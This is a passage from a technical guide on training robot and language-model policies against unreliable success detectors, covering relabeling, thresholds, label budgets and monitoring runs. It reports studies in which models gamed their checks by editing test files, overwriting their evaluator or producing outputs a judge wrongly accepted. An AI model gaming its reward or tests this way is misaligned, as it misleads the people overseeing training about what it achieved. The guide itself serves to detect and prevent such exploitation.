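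The researchers tested the methods on three tasks with a robot arm. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into any empty slot on a shelf.

| | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success images at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Time steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
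| **Success after training** | | | |
| Queries and automatic negatives (VICE-RAQ) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Queries only (RAQ) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Automatic negatives only (VICE) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 10 trials, so a result of 100% is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The gap between VICE-RAQ and the fixed classifier is far too large for chance in the trials to explain. The ranking of RAQ and VICE is less certain, because results can differ between training runs. On a simulated door-opening task with five training runs per method, RAQ and VICE each succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% in every run.

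The simulations also suggest that the learned classifier had a benefit besides error correction. Its score often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal, which gives the policy feedback before it succeeds. Agents that received a perfectly accurate reward, but only on success, failed to learn door opening in most runs. To smooth the score further, the researchers trained the classifier on blends of two images with blended labels. This greatly helped with opening the door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt pushing.

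Singh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task and acknowledge that their method shares nothing between tasks. At 80 success images and about 50 human labels per instruction, an agent with 100 instructions would need 8,000 images and about 5,000 labels. A vision-language detector could in principle apply one label to many instructions, but a few dozen labels may have much less effect on a model with billions of parameters than on the small network Singh and colleagues used.

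### Counting every visited state as a failure

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs examples of the desired outcome but no demonstrations of how to reach it. The method alternates between training the classifier to tell those examples from the states the policy visits and training the policy to reach states that the classifier misclassifies as examples. If a block behind the drawer earns a high score, the policy visits that state often. Each visit adds a negative example, so the score falls without any human label.

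The method needs no labels during training, but Singh and colleagues report that the original version could need several thousand success examples. It is still in use. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots, offers it alongside a fixed classifier.

The weakness appears when the policy starts to succeed, because its successes then also count as failures. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states, and that real successes look the same in both. If a share s of the visited states are successes, the best possible classifier gives a success a score of

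1 / (1 + s).

A success scores 0.95 when 5% of the visited states are successes (s = 0.05), 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%. Failures still score 0 in this ideal case, so the policy would score higher by succeeding. When the classifier scores every state, s tends to stay low, because even a successful episode consists mostly of states on the way to the goal. If it scores only final states, s equals the policy's success rate.

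Real classifiers can do worse than this. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) explains why, using a closely related imitation method. Once the policy's successes look like the examples, the classifier can reduce its training error only by finding irrelevant differences, such as the lighting. It may then give a low score to every state the policy reaches, including real successes. The problem can also arise early in training. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which used VICE on robots, notes that distinguishing the policy's states from the goal is easier than reaching the goal. The classifier can therefore learn so much faster than the policy that the reward becomes sparse, unless the engineer limits how sharply it can separate the policy's states from the goal.

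Xu and Denil's solution is to treat the visited states as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in that mixture. The classifier's error on the failures can then be estimated without labeling any of them:

error on failures × (1 − η) = error if all visited states were failures − η × error if the success examples were failures.

The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from calling real successes failures. In tests that included two simulated robot tasks with camera images, the method with this subtraction beat the ordinary method by a large margin. The subtraction requires an estimate of η, which changes as the policy improves, but a small random sample of labeled states could provide one.

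VICE-RAQ addresses the same weakness by asking a person whether states the policy reached are successes. Each "yes" adds a success filmed under the same lighting and from the same camera as the policy's failures, so the classifier is less likely to rely on irrelevant differences.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives some evidence that automatic negatives can counter exploitation. It trained language models to solve arithmetic problems, but they could also cheat by editing the file that tested their answers. Training on the test results alone taught them to edit the file. When the researchers added a classifier that distinguished human demonstrations from the model's outputs, the models rarely cheated and were nearly as accurate as with a perfect reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the classifier labeled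 it as typical of the model, which lowered the reward for cheating. They don't claim that this will always happen.

### What robot teams do now

Recent robot systems still rely on people during training, mostly to correct the policy and less often to relabel the detector's mistakes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behavior, describes HIL-SERL, the 2024 method that learned to insert a memory card. An operator takes over when the robot is about to go wrong, and the corrections become training data for the policy. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the operator watches for situations where the robot often fails, demonstrates what to do, and returns the robot and objects to those situations for more practice.

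These corrections speed up learning, but they don't by themselves change the detector. If the operator moves a block from behind the drawer into the drawer, the policy gets a good example, but the detector still accepts blocks behind the drawer. The operator has already seen the mistake, so recording a label would take little extra time.

Many teams do their labeling before training. Johannsmeier and Narang steered the robot by hand and labeled each frame as they recorded it, holding down a button whenever the image showed a success. They then froze the classifier for the whole run. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a general success judge trained in advance on 52,598 episodes, some of them failures by policies on real robots. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that collecting varied, labeled failures was too expensive for its real-robot tasks, so the researchers used the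 majority verdict of five queries to a large vision-language model instead of human labels.

Labeling in advance works best when the engineer can predict the failures, such as a half-inserted part. Predicting them for hundreds of household instructions would be much harder.

### Why labels go out of date

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a detector can pass an initial check and then miss later failures. A simulated robot had to put a cube in a tray and let go. In a common failure, the robot kept holding the cube above the tray floor. From the low front camera, the gap beneath the cube was easy to see when the cube was above the tray's rim, but the rim could hide the gap when the cube was lower.

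The initial test set for this camera contained only the higher position, and the detector accepted none of the failures. In a later test with both positions, it accepted none of 160 failures above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Guan and colleagues then trained policies only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, so the detector had no influence on training. The table compares these policies with the untrained one, averaged over 20 runs:

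| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end with the robot still holding the cube above the floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the detector accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures of this type, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained policies made far fewer mistakes, but the detector missed a larger share of those that remained. The policies can't have learned to exploit the detector, because they never received its verdicts. About half of the increase also appeared when the researchers refitted the policy to all its attempts, good and bad, so some of the increase came from their particular training procedure. Labels from the first day of such a run would mostly cover obvious failures and provide little information about the low position.

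When the policy trains against the detector, its new failures are more likely to be ones the detector accepts. Wan and colleagues therefore warn that a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training. Similarly, in work with language models, retraining a judge on errors found in use has reduced exploitation but left new errors.

### How often to use a trusted label

Egashira and colleagues tested how often training needs a perfect checker by substituting one for the faulty checker at regular intervals in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. When the faulty checker alone would have stalled progress, using the perfect checker in one of every 10 training steps was mostly enough to prevent this. The model learned more slowly than it would have with only the perfect checker, but its final performance was close. When the faulty checker rewarded the word "python", using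 the perfect checker in one step in 10 only delayed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

The average reward for a wrong answer containing "python" helps explain the difference. It is 0.9 when a perfect checker is used in one of every 10 steps, and 0.5 when it is used in one of every two. The average was also 0.5 under the earlier rule that applied to only half of those answers, which the models did not exploit.

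Even when the trusted steps protected performance, they usually didn't remove the exploit. The models learned to combine the rewarded pattern with correct arithmetic, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The checker then gave every answer the same reward, so the models learned only from the trusted steps.

These intervals can't be applied directly to human relabeling. Each step contained 256 answers, so one step in 10 required 12,800 trusted verdicts over 500 steps, and one in two required 64,000. That is feasible for a program but not for a person. But Egashira and colleagues never retrained the faulty checker. In a relabeling loop, one label can change the reward for every similar state that follows, so a person may need to supply far fewer labels. The experiment mainly shows that how often trusted verdicts are needed depends on the error. A false positive that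 replaces real success needs a much faster response than one that can occur alongside it.

Another language-model study, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), found that auditing only some cases can also reduce exploitation in unaudited cases. This happens when correcting the audited cases changes the policy in a way that discourages the exploit elsewhere.

### Targeted and random labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested which problems are worth labeling. They trained language models on math problems, with the models giving eight answers to each. Without a label, the most common answer counted as correct. This worked at first, but the models increasingly agreed on wrong answers, and performance collapsed. The researchers then supplied the true answers to 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing those problems. The table shows average scores on six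 math tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Problems with true answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the least agreement among answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% with the lowest-probability answers | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

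Labeling randomly chosen problems was hardly better than labeling none, and labeling the problems where the model seemed least sure was no more useful. The targeted method, CARE, gave most of the benefit of labeling every problem and avoided the collapse. These results support Singh and colleagues' view that uncertainty is a poor guide to which labels to request, although the two tasks are very different.

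CARE estimates how much a true label would change the update, measured as the distance between the group's advantages under the current verdicts and under the correct ones. For a group of eight robot episodes, the distance is 0 if every verdict is right. If the detector rewards one failure along with the group's only success, the distance is 2.4. If it rewards the failure and misses the success, the distance is 4.3, and a correction would help most. Computing the distance requires the true label, so CARE trains two small classifiers to predict it from the model's answers and internal activations.

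However, CARE also discards problems, which makes the comparison less clear. For the two larger models, it bought labels for 20% of the problems, kept the majority answer for the 25% where it seemed most reliable, and dropped the other 55%. The other methods trained on every majority answer, right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained those methods only on labeled problems, the methods consistently improved, though CARE still beat most of them. An engineer who can't target labels well should therefore consider leaving doubtful groups out of the update.

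Labeling a group also takes more labels for a robot than for a math problem. One true answer to a math problem determines the reward for all eight attempts, but each robot episode needs its own label. Labeling 20% of the groups therefore means watching 20% of all episodes.

### A label budget for one run

Singh and colleagues don't report how long each answer took. If a person needs 10 seconds to judge a still image, the 75 questions in the book task take under 13 minutes. But the questions arrived about every 2.4 minutes for three hours, so someone had to stay nearby. Saving the questions for a few longer sessions would free that person, though the policy would train longer on each detector error.

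Judging a whole episode takes more time. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds per video, and a red-block run has 5,040 episodes, as many as one training run in *CriticHack*:

| Episodes labeled | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,040 | 42 |
| Half, as with a trusted verdict in every second step | 2,520 | 21 |
| 20%, as in the CARE comparison | 1,008 | 8.4 |
| 10%, as with a trusted verdict in every tenth step | 504 | 4.2 |

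A person could label 200 random episodes at the start, then pause the run ten times to label the 30 highest-scoring new episodes and 10 random ones each time. If a second person also labeled 60 episodes to check for disagreement, the total would be 660 labels, or 5.5 hours at 30 seconds per label. Resetting the scene, discussing unclear cases and retraining the detector would take more time.

Thirty labels are most useful early in training. Each of the ten stretches of training contains 504 episodes, and at the initial error rates only about 13 of them would score above 0.9, so a person could check every rewarded episode before the policy learned from it. Only the labeler's own false positives would remain. Once half of the episodes succeed, about 100 would pass the threshold, and 30 labels would cover less than a third of them. By then precision is much higher, so each label is also less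 likely to find an error.

### When the labeler is wrong

People also mislabel states, and Wan and colleagues note that researchers seldom report how often. Occasional mistakes should do limited harm, much like random detector errors. In VICE-RAQ, a wrong "no" has no effect because the state was already a negative example, but a wrong "yes" leaves a failure among the success examples and raises the score of every similar state. If 50 of the 75 images in the book task were failures and the labeler got 5% of those wrong, two or three of the roughly 107 success examples would be failures. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the labeler answers "yes".

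A mistake that labelers make consistently is much worse. If the camera can't show the gap under a cube held inside the tray, a person looking at the same image will probably accept it, as the detector did. Retraining would then make the detector more confident in the error, and the policy would get more reward for holding the cube there. A second labeler with the same image would not help.

The labeler needs extra evidence, just as when measuring the detector's errors. For the tray, a side camera or a reading from the gripper would show whether the robot had let go. For an agent that operates a computer, the labeler can open the application and check whether the file was saved. If the detector doesn't receive the same evidence, it may not be able to learn the distinction from the new labels. It would have to lower its score for every image that looks like the relabeled failures, including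 images of real successes. In that case, it is better to give the detector the extra camera or sensor too.

Some outcomes remain unclear even with good evidence. Test sets often leave these cases out. *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models judge robot tasks, excludes episodes that another benchmark had rated 4 out of 5, because they were ambiguous near-completions. A training run can't avoid such episodes, since a policy that is close to succeeding produces many of them. The labeler should be able to answer "can't tell", and the engineer can keep those episodes out of both the detector's training data and the policy update. If many of these answers concern one instruction, the instruction or the camera probably needs to change.

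## Choosing a combination and watching the run

The five measures overlap. A higher threshold, a vote and an uncertainty penalty may all reject the same doubtful episode, and each also rejects some real successes. Using them all at their strictest settings could leave the agent with almost no reward, so an engineer first has to decide how cautious the detector should be.

### Two detectors and two base rates

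Suppose the engineer raises the lenient red-block detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.85, and the resulting "cautious detector" has a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The table compares the two detectors at the start of training, when 5% of episodes succeed, and later, when 40% do. The rows for repeatable errors use the same assumptions as before.

| | Lenient, 5% | Cautious, 5% | Lenient, 40% | Cautious, 40% |
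|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 30% | 72% | 84% | 97% |
| Groups of eight with a reward | 69% | 24% | 98% | 84% |
| Groups of eight with a rewarded true success | 28% | 18% | 95% | 83% |
| Random errors: speed compared with a perfect detector | 63% | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Repeatable errors: true successes after training | 19% | 21% | 74% | 77% |
| Repeatable errors: false positives after training | 43% | 7% | 14% | 2% |

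Selecting by J favors the lenient detector, while selecting by precision favors the cautious one. Gupta and Joshi list this conflict among the open disagreements in language-model research. In the red-block example, the better choice depends on whether the policy can learn to repeat the errors.

If the errors are random, learning starts about 27% faster with the lenient detector in groups of eight. The lenient detector's lead shrinks to about 10% in groups of 16, and in groups of 64 the cautious detector is about 20% faster. The cautious detector's rare rewards have a small standard deviation, which helps it under the formula from Rad and colleagues.

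If the errors are repeatable, the cautious detector is clearly better at a base rate of 5%. It also requires fewer extra episodes than its lower share of rewarded groups suggests, because 59% of the lenient detector's rewarded groups contain only false positive rewards, compared with 25% of the cautious detector's. The robot needs about 29 episodes with the lenient detector to get one group with a rewarded true success, and about 44 with the cautious one.

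The case for leniency is stronger at a base rate of 40%. With random errors, the lenient detector is now faster at any group size. With repeatable errors, it still leaves more false positives, but true success is only three points lower. Training is also no longer likely to concentrate on the block behind the drawer, because real success is the most common rewarded behavior (32% of episodes, against 6%).

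The balance changes when precision passes 50%, which happens at a base rate of

false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + recall).

This is 11% for the lenient detector and 2% for the cautious one in the worst case, where all false positives are the same behavior. A reasonable plan is to start with the cautious detector and lower the threshold once fresh labels show that precision at the lower threshold is well above half.

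The engineer can label a few dozen accepted failures and sort them by what went wrong to find out which kind of error the detector makes. If several show a block behind the drawer, the error is probably repeatable. In Zhang's Python exercises, the errors involved no trick the agent could repeat, and the share of false positives stayed flat even when training ran twice as long, so caution would have helped little. If the sample is too small to tell, it is safer to assume that the errors are repeatable. If that assumption is wrong, early learning in groups of eight slows by about a fifth, whereas wrongly assuming that the errors aren't repeatable could lead to rewarded failures in 43% of episodes.

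### What each measure removes and costs

| Measure | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Effect on reward | Computation | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Low-scoring false positives (6 of 8 in *VLAW*) | Confident errors, such as the wrong drawer | Lost a third of accepted successes in *VLAW* | Almost none | Labels for choosing and testing the threshold |
| Abstention | Verdicts on doubtful episodes | Confident errors | In the red-block example, affects 40% of true successes | Little, unless a costlier checker decides | Little, unless a person decides |
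| Unanimous ensemble | Errors that at least one member avoids (40% of false positives in the test by Yang and colleagues) | Errors that all members share | Lost 17% of accepted successes in the same test | Up to one query per member and episode | Labels for checking whether members share errors |
| Uncertainty penalty | False positives on which detectors disagree | False positives on which they agree | Less reward for new ways of succeeding | Several detectors or queries | Labels for choosing the weight |
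| Relabeling | Repeated errors that a person can recognize | Errors the labeler shares, and new ones since the last session | Can restore reward for missed successes | Retraining the detector | The most (25–75 answers per task for Singh and colleagues) |

Before adding any of these, the engineer should check whether the detector has the evidence it needs. The next table applies error reductions from earlier experiments to 1,000 red-block episodes. The figures for extra queries come from Yang and colleagues. Those for the camera come from Bedi's simulated peg task, where conditions were unusually easy for the camera.

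| Detector | Rewarded successes | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Cautious | 25 | 9.5 | 72% |
| Cautious, with three more queries | 21 | 6 | 78% |
| Lenient, with a second camera | 40 | 6 | 87% |

The extra queries remove about four false positives and four successes. The camera improves both J and precision, so the engineer no longer has to choose between them. Hiding an agent's own claims of success from the detector is even easier to try.

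The engineer should set the threshold next, because the labels needed to measure the detector can also be used for this. Human relabeling should follow early in training, while the detector accepts few enough episodes for a person to check nearly all of them. After that, the engineer can add a second detector that uses a different model or different evidence, and run it only on episodes the first one accepts. Abstention becomes useful when a more expensive checker is available to settle the doubtful cases. The uncertainty penalty should come last because it needs an ensemble, its weight is hard to choose, and it can discourage the agent from trying new solutions.

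Some projects need a different order. If nobody is available to label during the run, the second detector should come before relabeling. Much the same applies to a team that can't retrain its large vision-language detector, though a person can still remove false positives from the update by hand. On a physical robot, where each success may take an hour to produce, a more resource-intensive checker may be worth adding before raising the threshold. If the detector already misses most successes, raising the threshold would probably do more harm than good.

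This order is based on arithmetic and separate experiments, because none of the experiments described here compared whole combinations. Gupta and Joshi found only seven language-model studies that had tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No defense had worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

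### Making up for sparser reward

Scarce reward can encourage exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language models that could overwrite their own evaluator. The models' first attempts failed and they gave up for a while, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce.

If a share p of episodes earns a reward, the chance that a group of G episodes teaches the policy nothing is

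p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With the cautious detector and a 5% base rate, 76% of groups of eight carry no signal. One response is to discard these groups and keep drawing new ones. The robot would then need 33 episodes per useful group, against 12 with the lenient detector, according to the formula Deng and colleagues give for this method. Redrawing also takes many episodes once the agent is good. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that two thirds of groups of eight carry no signal when 95% of attempts earn a reward.

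**Larger groups.** Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, studied this problem by training a 9-billion-parameter language model on school math with a checker they treated as correct. In one run with groups of four, 69% of 800 logged groups carried no signal, with all four answers wrong in about 55% of groups and right in 14.5%. The formula predicts 32% for a model that solves every problem a quarter of the time. The real figure was higher because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others.

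The same thing can happen to an agent with many instructions. If every instruction succeeded 5% of the time, a perfect detector would find both successes and failures in 34% of groups of eight. If one instruction in ten succeeded half the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 5%, but only 10% of groups would be mixed.

Nie and colleagues compared two group sizes and two ways of computing the advantage. One uses the usual group average, and the other gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group.

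| | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the group average | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed +1 or −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%. Each figure is an average over seven runs, except the last, which covers five. Larger groups recovered most of the lost learning but required twice as many answers per update. Some training settings, including the maximum answer length, also differed between the two group sizes.

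Much of the gain in the main test may come from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected length or format. In a separate test with random sampling and longer answers, the untrained model already solved 81.4% of 200 questions. Training with groups of four raised this to 85.3% with the group average and 93.2% with the fixed values. On harder problems with groups of eight, the fixed values did slightly worse than the group average (29.3% against 32.3%). A weaker model trained with the fixed values in groups of four did not improve.

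With an unreliable detector, a fixed advantage of +1 also risks strengthening an exploit after the policy has fully learned it. The detector then accepts all eight episodes, and ordinary group-relative training would stop reinforcing them.

**Easier tasks first.** Instructions that the agent sometimes follows produce the most mixed groups. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) selects such tasks for web agents and reports a higher average score than redrawing groups, with fewer attempts and tool calls. Its estimate of each task's success rate accounts for the number of attempts, since no successes in 8 attempts is much weaker evidence of a low success rate than none in 80.

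An unreliable detector can distort this selection. If the agent always fails at an instruction and the lenient detector accepts 10% of the failures, 57% of groups of eight will look mixed. The method would then favor an instruction on which every reward is false. A few human labels for each frequently chosen instruction would reveal this.

**Demonstrations.** A demonstration can also supply the first part of a task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts a language model partway through a reference solution to a hard math problem, and many problems that had given no signal become learnable. Ordinary training had solved only about 35% of them, even with 16 attempts each. For the red-block task, a robot could start with the block already in its gripper above the open drawer. Unlike larger groups, easier starts and easier instructions raise the base rate. If 40% of these episodes succeed, even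 the lenient detector has a precision of 84%. The engineer must still measure success from the ordinary starting position.

An exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching new situations, doesn't depend on the detector, so it can't add false positives. It worked well with the strict BiMI reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it may lead a physical robot into unsafe situations.

**Progress rewards.** A model can score how far an episode got, so that failures no longer all earn zero, but this can bring back false positives. *SOLE-R1* found that reward models often gave moderate progress scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, such as a gripper lined up with an object. If a robot earns a progress score of up to 1 at every step and the episode ends when it succeeds, hovering near the drawer at 0.5 for 100 steps would earn 50, while finishing in 20 steps would earn at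 most 20.

Rewarding only the change in progress removes the incentive to hover, because the robot then receives the 0.5 only once, but a false score in the final state still adds reward. Training the progress model on failures also helps. When *SOLE-R1* trained its model only on expert videos, the model gave inflated scores to states near the goal, and exploitation increased substantially.

Deng and colleagues limit the damage by capping the score:

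reward = success + λ × quality, with λ between 0 and 1.

Quality also lies between 0 and 1, so a failure that the detector recognizes cannot earn more than a success. But the cap loses its effect when the detector rejects the whole group. If one of eight failures has a slightly higher quality score than the others, its advantage is +2.65 however small λ is, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. This could happen in three quarters of the groups at first with the cautious detector.

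Some evidence suggests that progress scores are safe to use if they are restricted to groups in which every attempt failed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model learned to exploit a model that scored its reasoning steps when those scores were the whole reward, but not when the researchers used them only after every attempt had failed. Under that restriction, the scores influence training less as successes become common. An engineer who tries this with a robot should still label some of the failures that received the highest progress scores.

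### What to watch during training

The most useful comparison is between the detector's reward and success as a person labels it. *SOLE-R1* plots the two against each other for each task, which separates exploitation from rewards that are too weak to learn from. A rise in true success doesn't rule out exploitation, as the wrong-drawer experiment showed, so the engineer should also follow precision and the estimated false-positive rate:

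false-positive rate = (share accepted − recall × share truly successful) / (1 − share truly successful).

Suppose labels on a random sample of episodes show that true success has reached 10%. The cautious detector should accept about 6% of episodes if its error rates haven't changed. If it accepts 20%, its false-positive rate has risen from 1% to about 17%, assuming recall is still 0.5.

The engineer can spot one warning sign, a sudden rise in accepted episodes, without labeling anything. Among 504 early episodes, the cautious detector should accept about 17. Accepting 30 by chance would be unlikely, though less so because attempts at the same instruction tend to succeed or fail together. But the detector would also accept about 30 if true success rose from 5% to 10%, so the engineer should label the accepted episodes rather than stop the run.

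An alarm that reacts only to sudden jumps would miss many cases of exploitation. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) found that exploitation in games, simulated robots and other test environments emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. In language-model studies that Gupta and Joshi cite, models began exploiting deliberately biased judges after 68 to 478 training steps, and other runs settled on a useless output within about 170. Checking every 50 updates would have given at least one check before each of these failures.

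A third sign is that episodes increasingly end in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which 94% of a language model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. For a robot, the engineer can compare the last images of 30 accepted episodes side by side, or group them automatically by similarity. Successful training can also reduce variety, because the policy may settle on one good method, so a person has to look at what the endings have in common. The usual statistic for variety is entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are, but Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign that training is going well.

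### Evaluator stress tests

A stress test changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict and measures how much the score moves. For text, Akter and colleagues rewrite an answer's format while keeping its content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They also change the content while keeping the format, and then calculate

format share = score lost from format changes / (score lost from format changes + score lost from content changes).

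A share above 0.6 counts as a sign of exploitation. For agents in simulators, the corresponding change could be a slightly different physics setting. If a high reward disappears under the new setting, the agent was probably using a bug.

| | Precision | Recall | Labeled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 78.4% | 81.7% | 2,156 episodes |
| Language models, with GPT-4 as the judge | 74.2% | 78.6% | 1,200 answer pairs across all judges |

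In the language-model tests, the warning typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. The runs had ten checkpoints.

The result for agents is weaker evidence for stress testing than it appears, because *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for a set of six monitors. These check for things like unusual rewards or action sequences, and their descriptions don't mention changing the episode the way a stress test does. Some of the monitors compare the training reward with the true objective, which a team that depends on a goal detector can't observe without labels.

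The precision also depends on how common exploitation is. Experts found it in 21.3% of the agents' episodes, which implies the monitors wrongly flagged about 6% of the honest ones. If only 2% of episodes contained exploits, about four in five alarms would be false.

Stress tests are also bad at finding exploits that survive the changes. Akter and colleagues built three kinds of these exploits for language models: confident false statements, agreement with whatever the user believed, and invented citations. The stress test caught 12–18% of them. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings caught 67–71%, and the combined monitors caught 71–75%.

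A block behind the drawer is probably an exploit of this type. Changing the tablecloth or the lighting would leave the detector's score high, so the episode would pass the test. Moving the camera would be a better test because it could bring the block into view. The engineer should choose changes that target suspected errors, and use labels first for the comparison with true success.

### When to pause, go back and relabel

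The engineer should write down the rules before the run, because seeing a promising reward curve might tempt them to set looser ones. The limits below are only starting points, chosen for the red-block example.

| What the check shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The same new false positive appears twice | Label similar episodes, retrain the detector and continue |
| At most 15 of 30 randomly chosen accepted episodes truly succeeded | Pause |
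| The detector accepts more episodes while true success is flat or falling | Pause |
| True success is clearly lower than at an earlier check | Return to the earlier policy |
| Accepted episodes and true success both stay low | Look for missed successes, then try easier starts or a lower threshold |

If the cautious detector's precision were still 72%, a sample of 30 would contain 15 or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 7%, which is acceptable if a pause only means labeling more episodes. The 30 episodes must be chosen at random, not by score.

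During a pause, the policy stops learning while people label more of its accepted episodes. Akter and colleagues suggest a similar amount of labeling for language models, with 100 samples at the start and 50 more if the monitors raise alarms at more than a fifth of checks. They also recommend resetting the alarm limits every 20 checkpoints.

The engineer should decide whether to go back to an earlier policy based on how much real skill the current one has lost. If true success is as high as before, the engineer can retrain the detector and continue from the current policy. If the exploit has replaced success, the policy may succeed too rarely for a corrected detector to have much to reward. When true success falls from 20% to 1%, the share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success falls from 83% to 8%. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a behavior whose probability has reached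 zero can't return through this kind of training. The engineer should therefore save the policy at every check and return to the last one with acceptable labeled precision and success, rather than the one with the highest detector reward, which may be the worst choice.

The episodes from the abandoned policy are still useful because they show the exploit many times. The engineer can label them, add some to the detector's training data and hold back the rest. Before training resumes, the retrained detector should reject the exploit in the held-back episodes and still accept real successes. The engineer also needs to set the threshold again, since the retrained detector's scores may have a different scale.

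Fixing one exploit doesn't prevent others. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted certain meaningless outputs. After its developers retrained it on the outputs they had found, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and runs no longer collapsed. But a fresh search still found outputs that retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time, so the engineer should check the run more often for the first few hundred updates after a restart. If the same exploit returns after a second round of relabeling, the detector probably lacks information the labelers have and needs another source of evidence.
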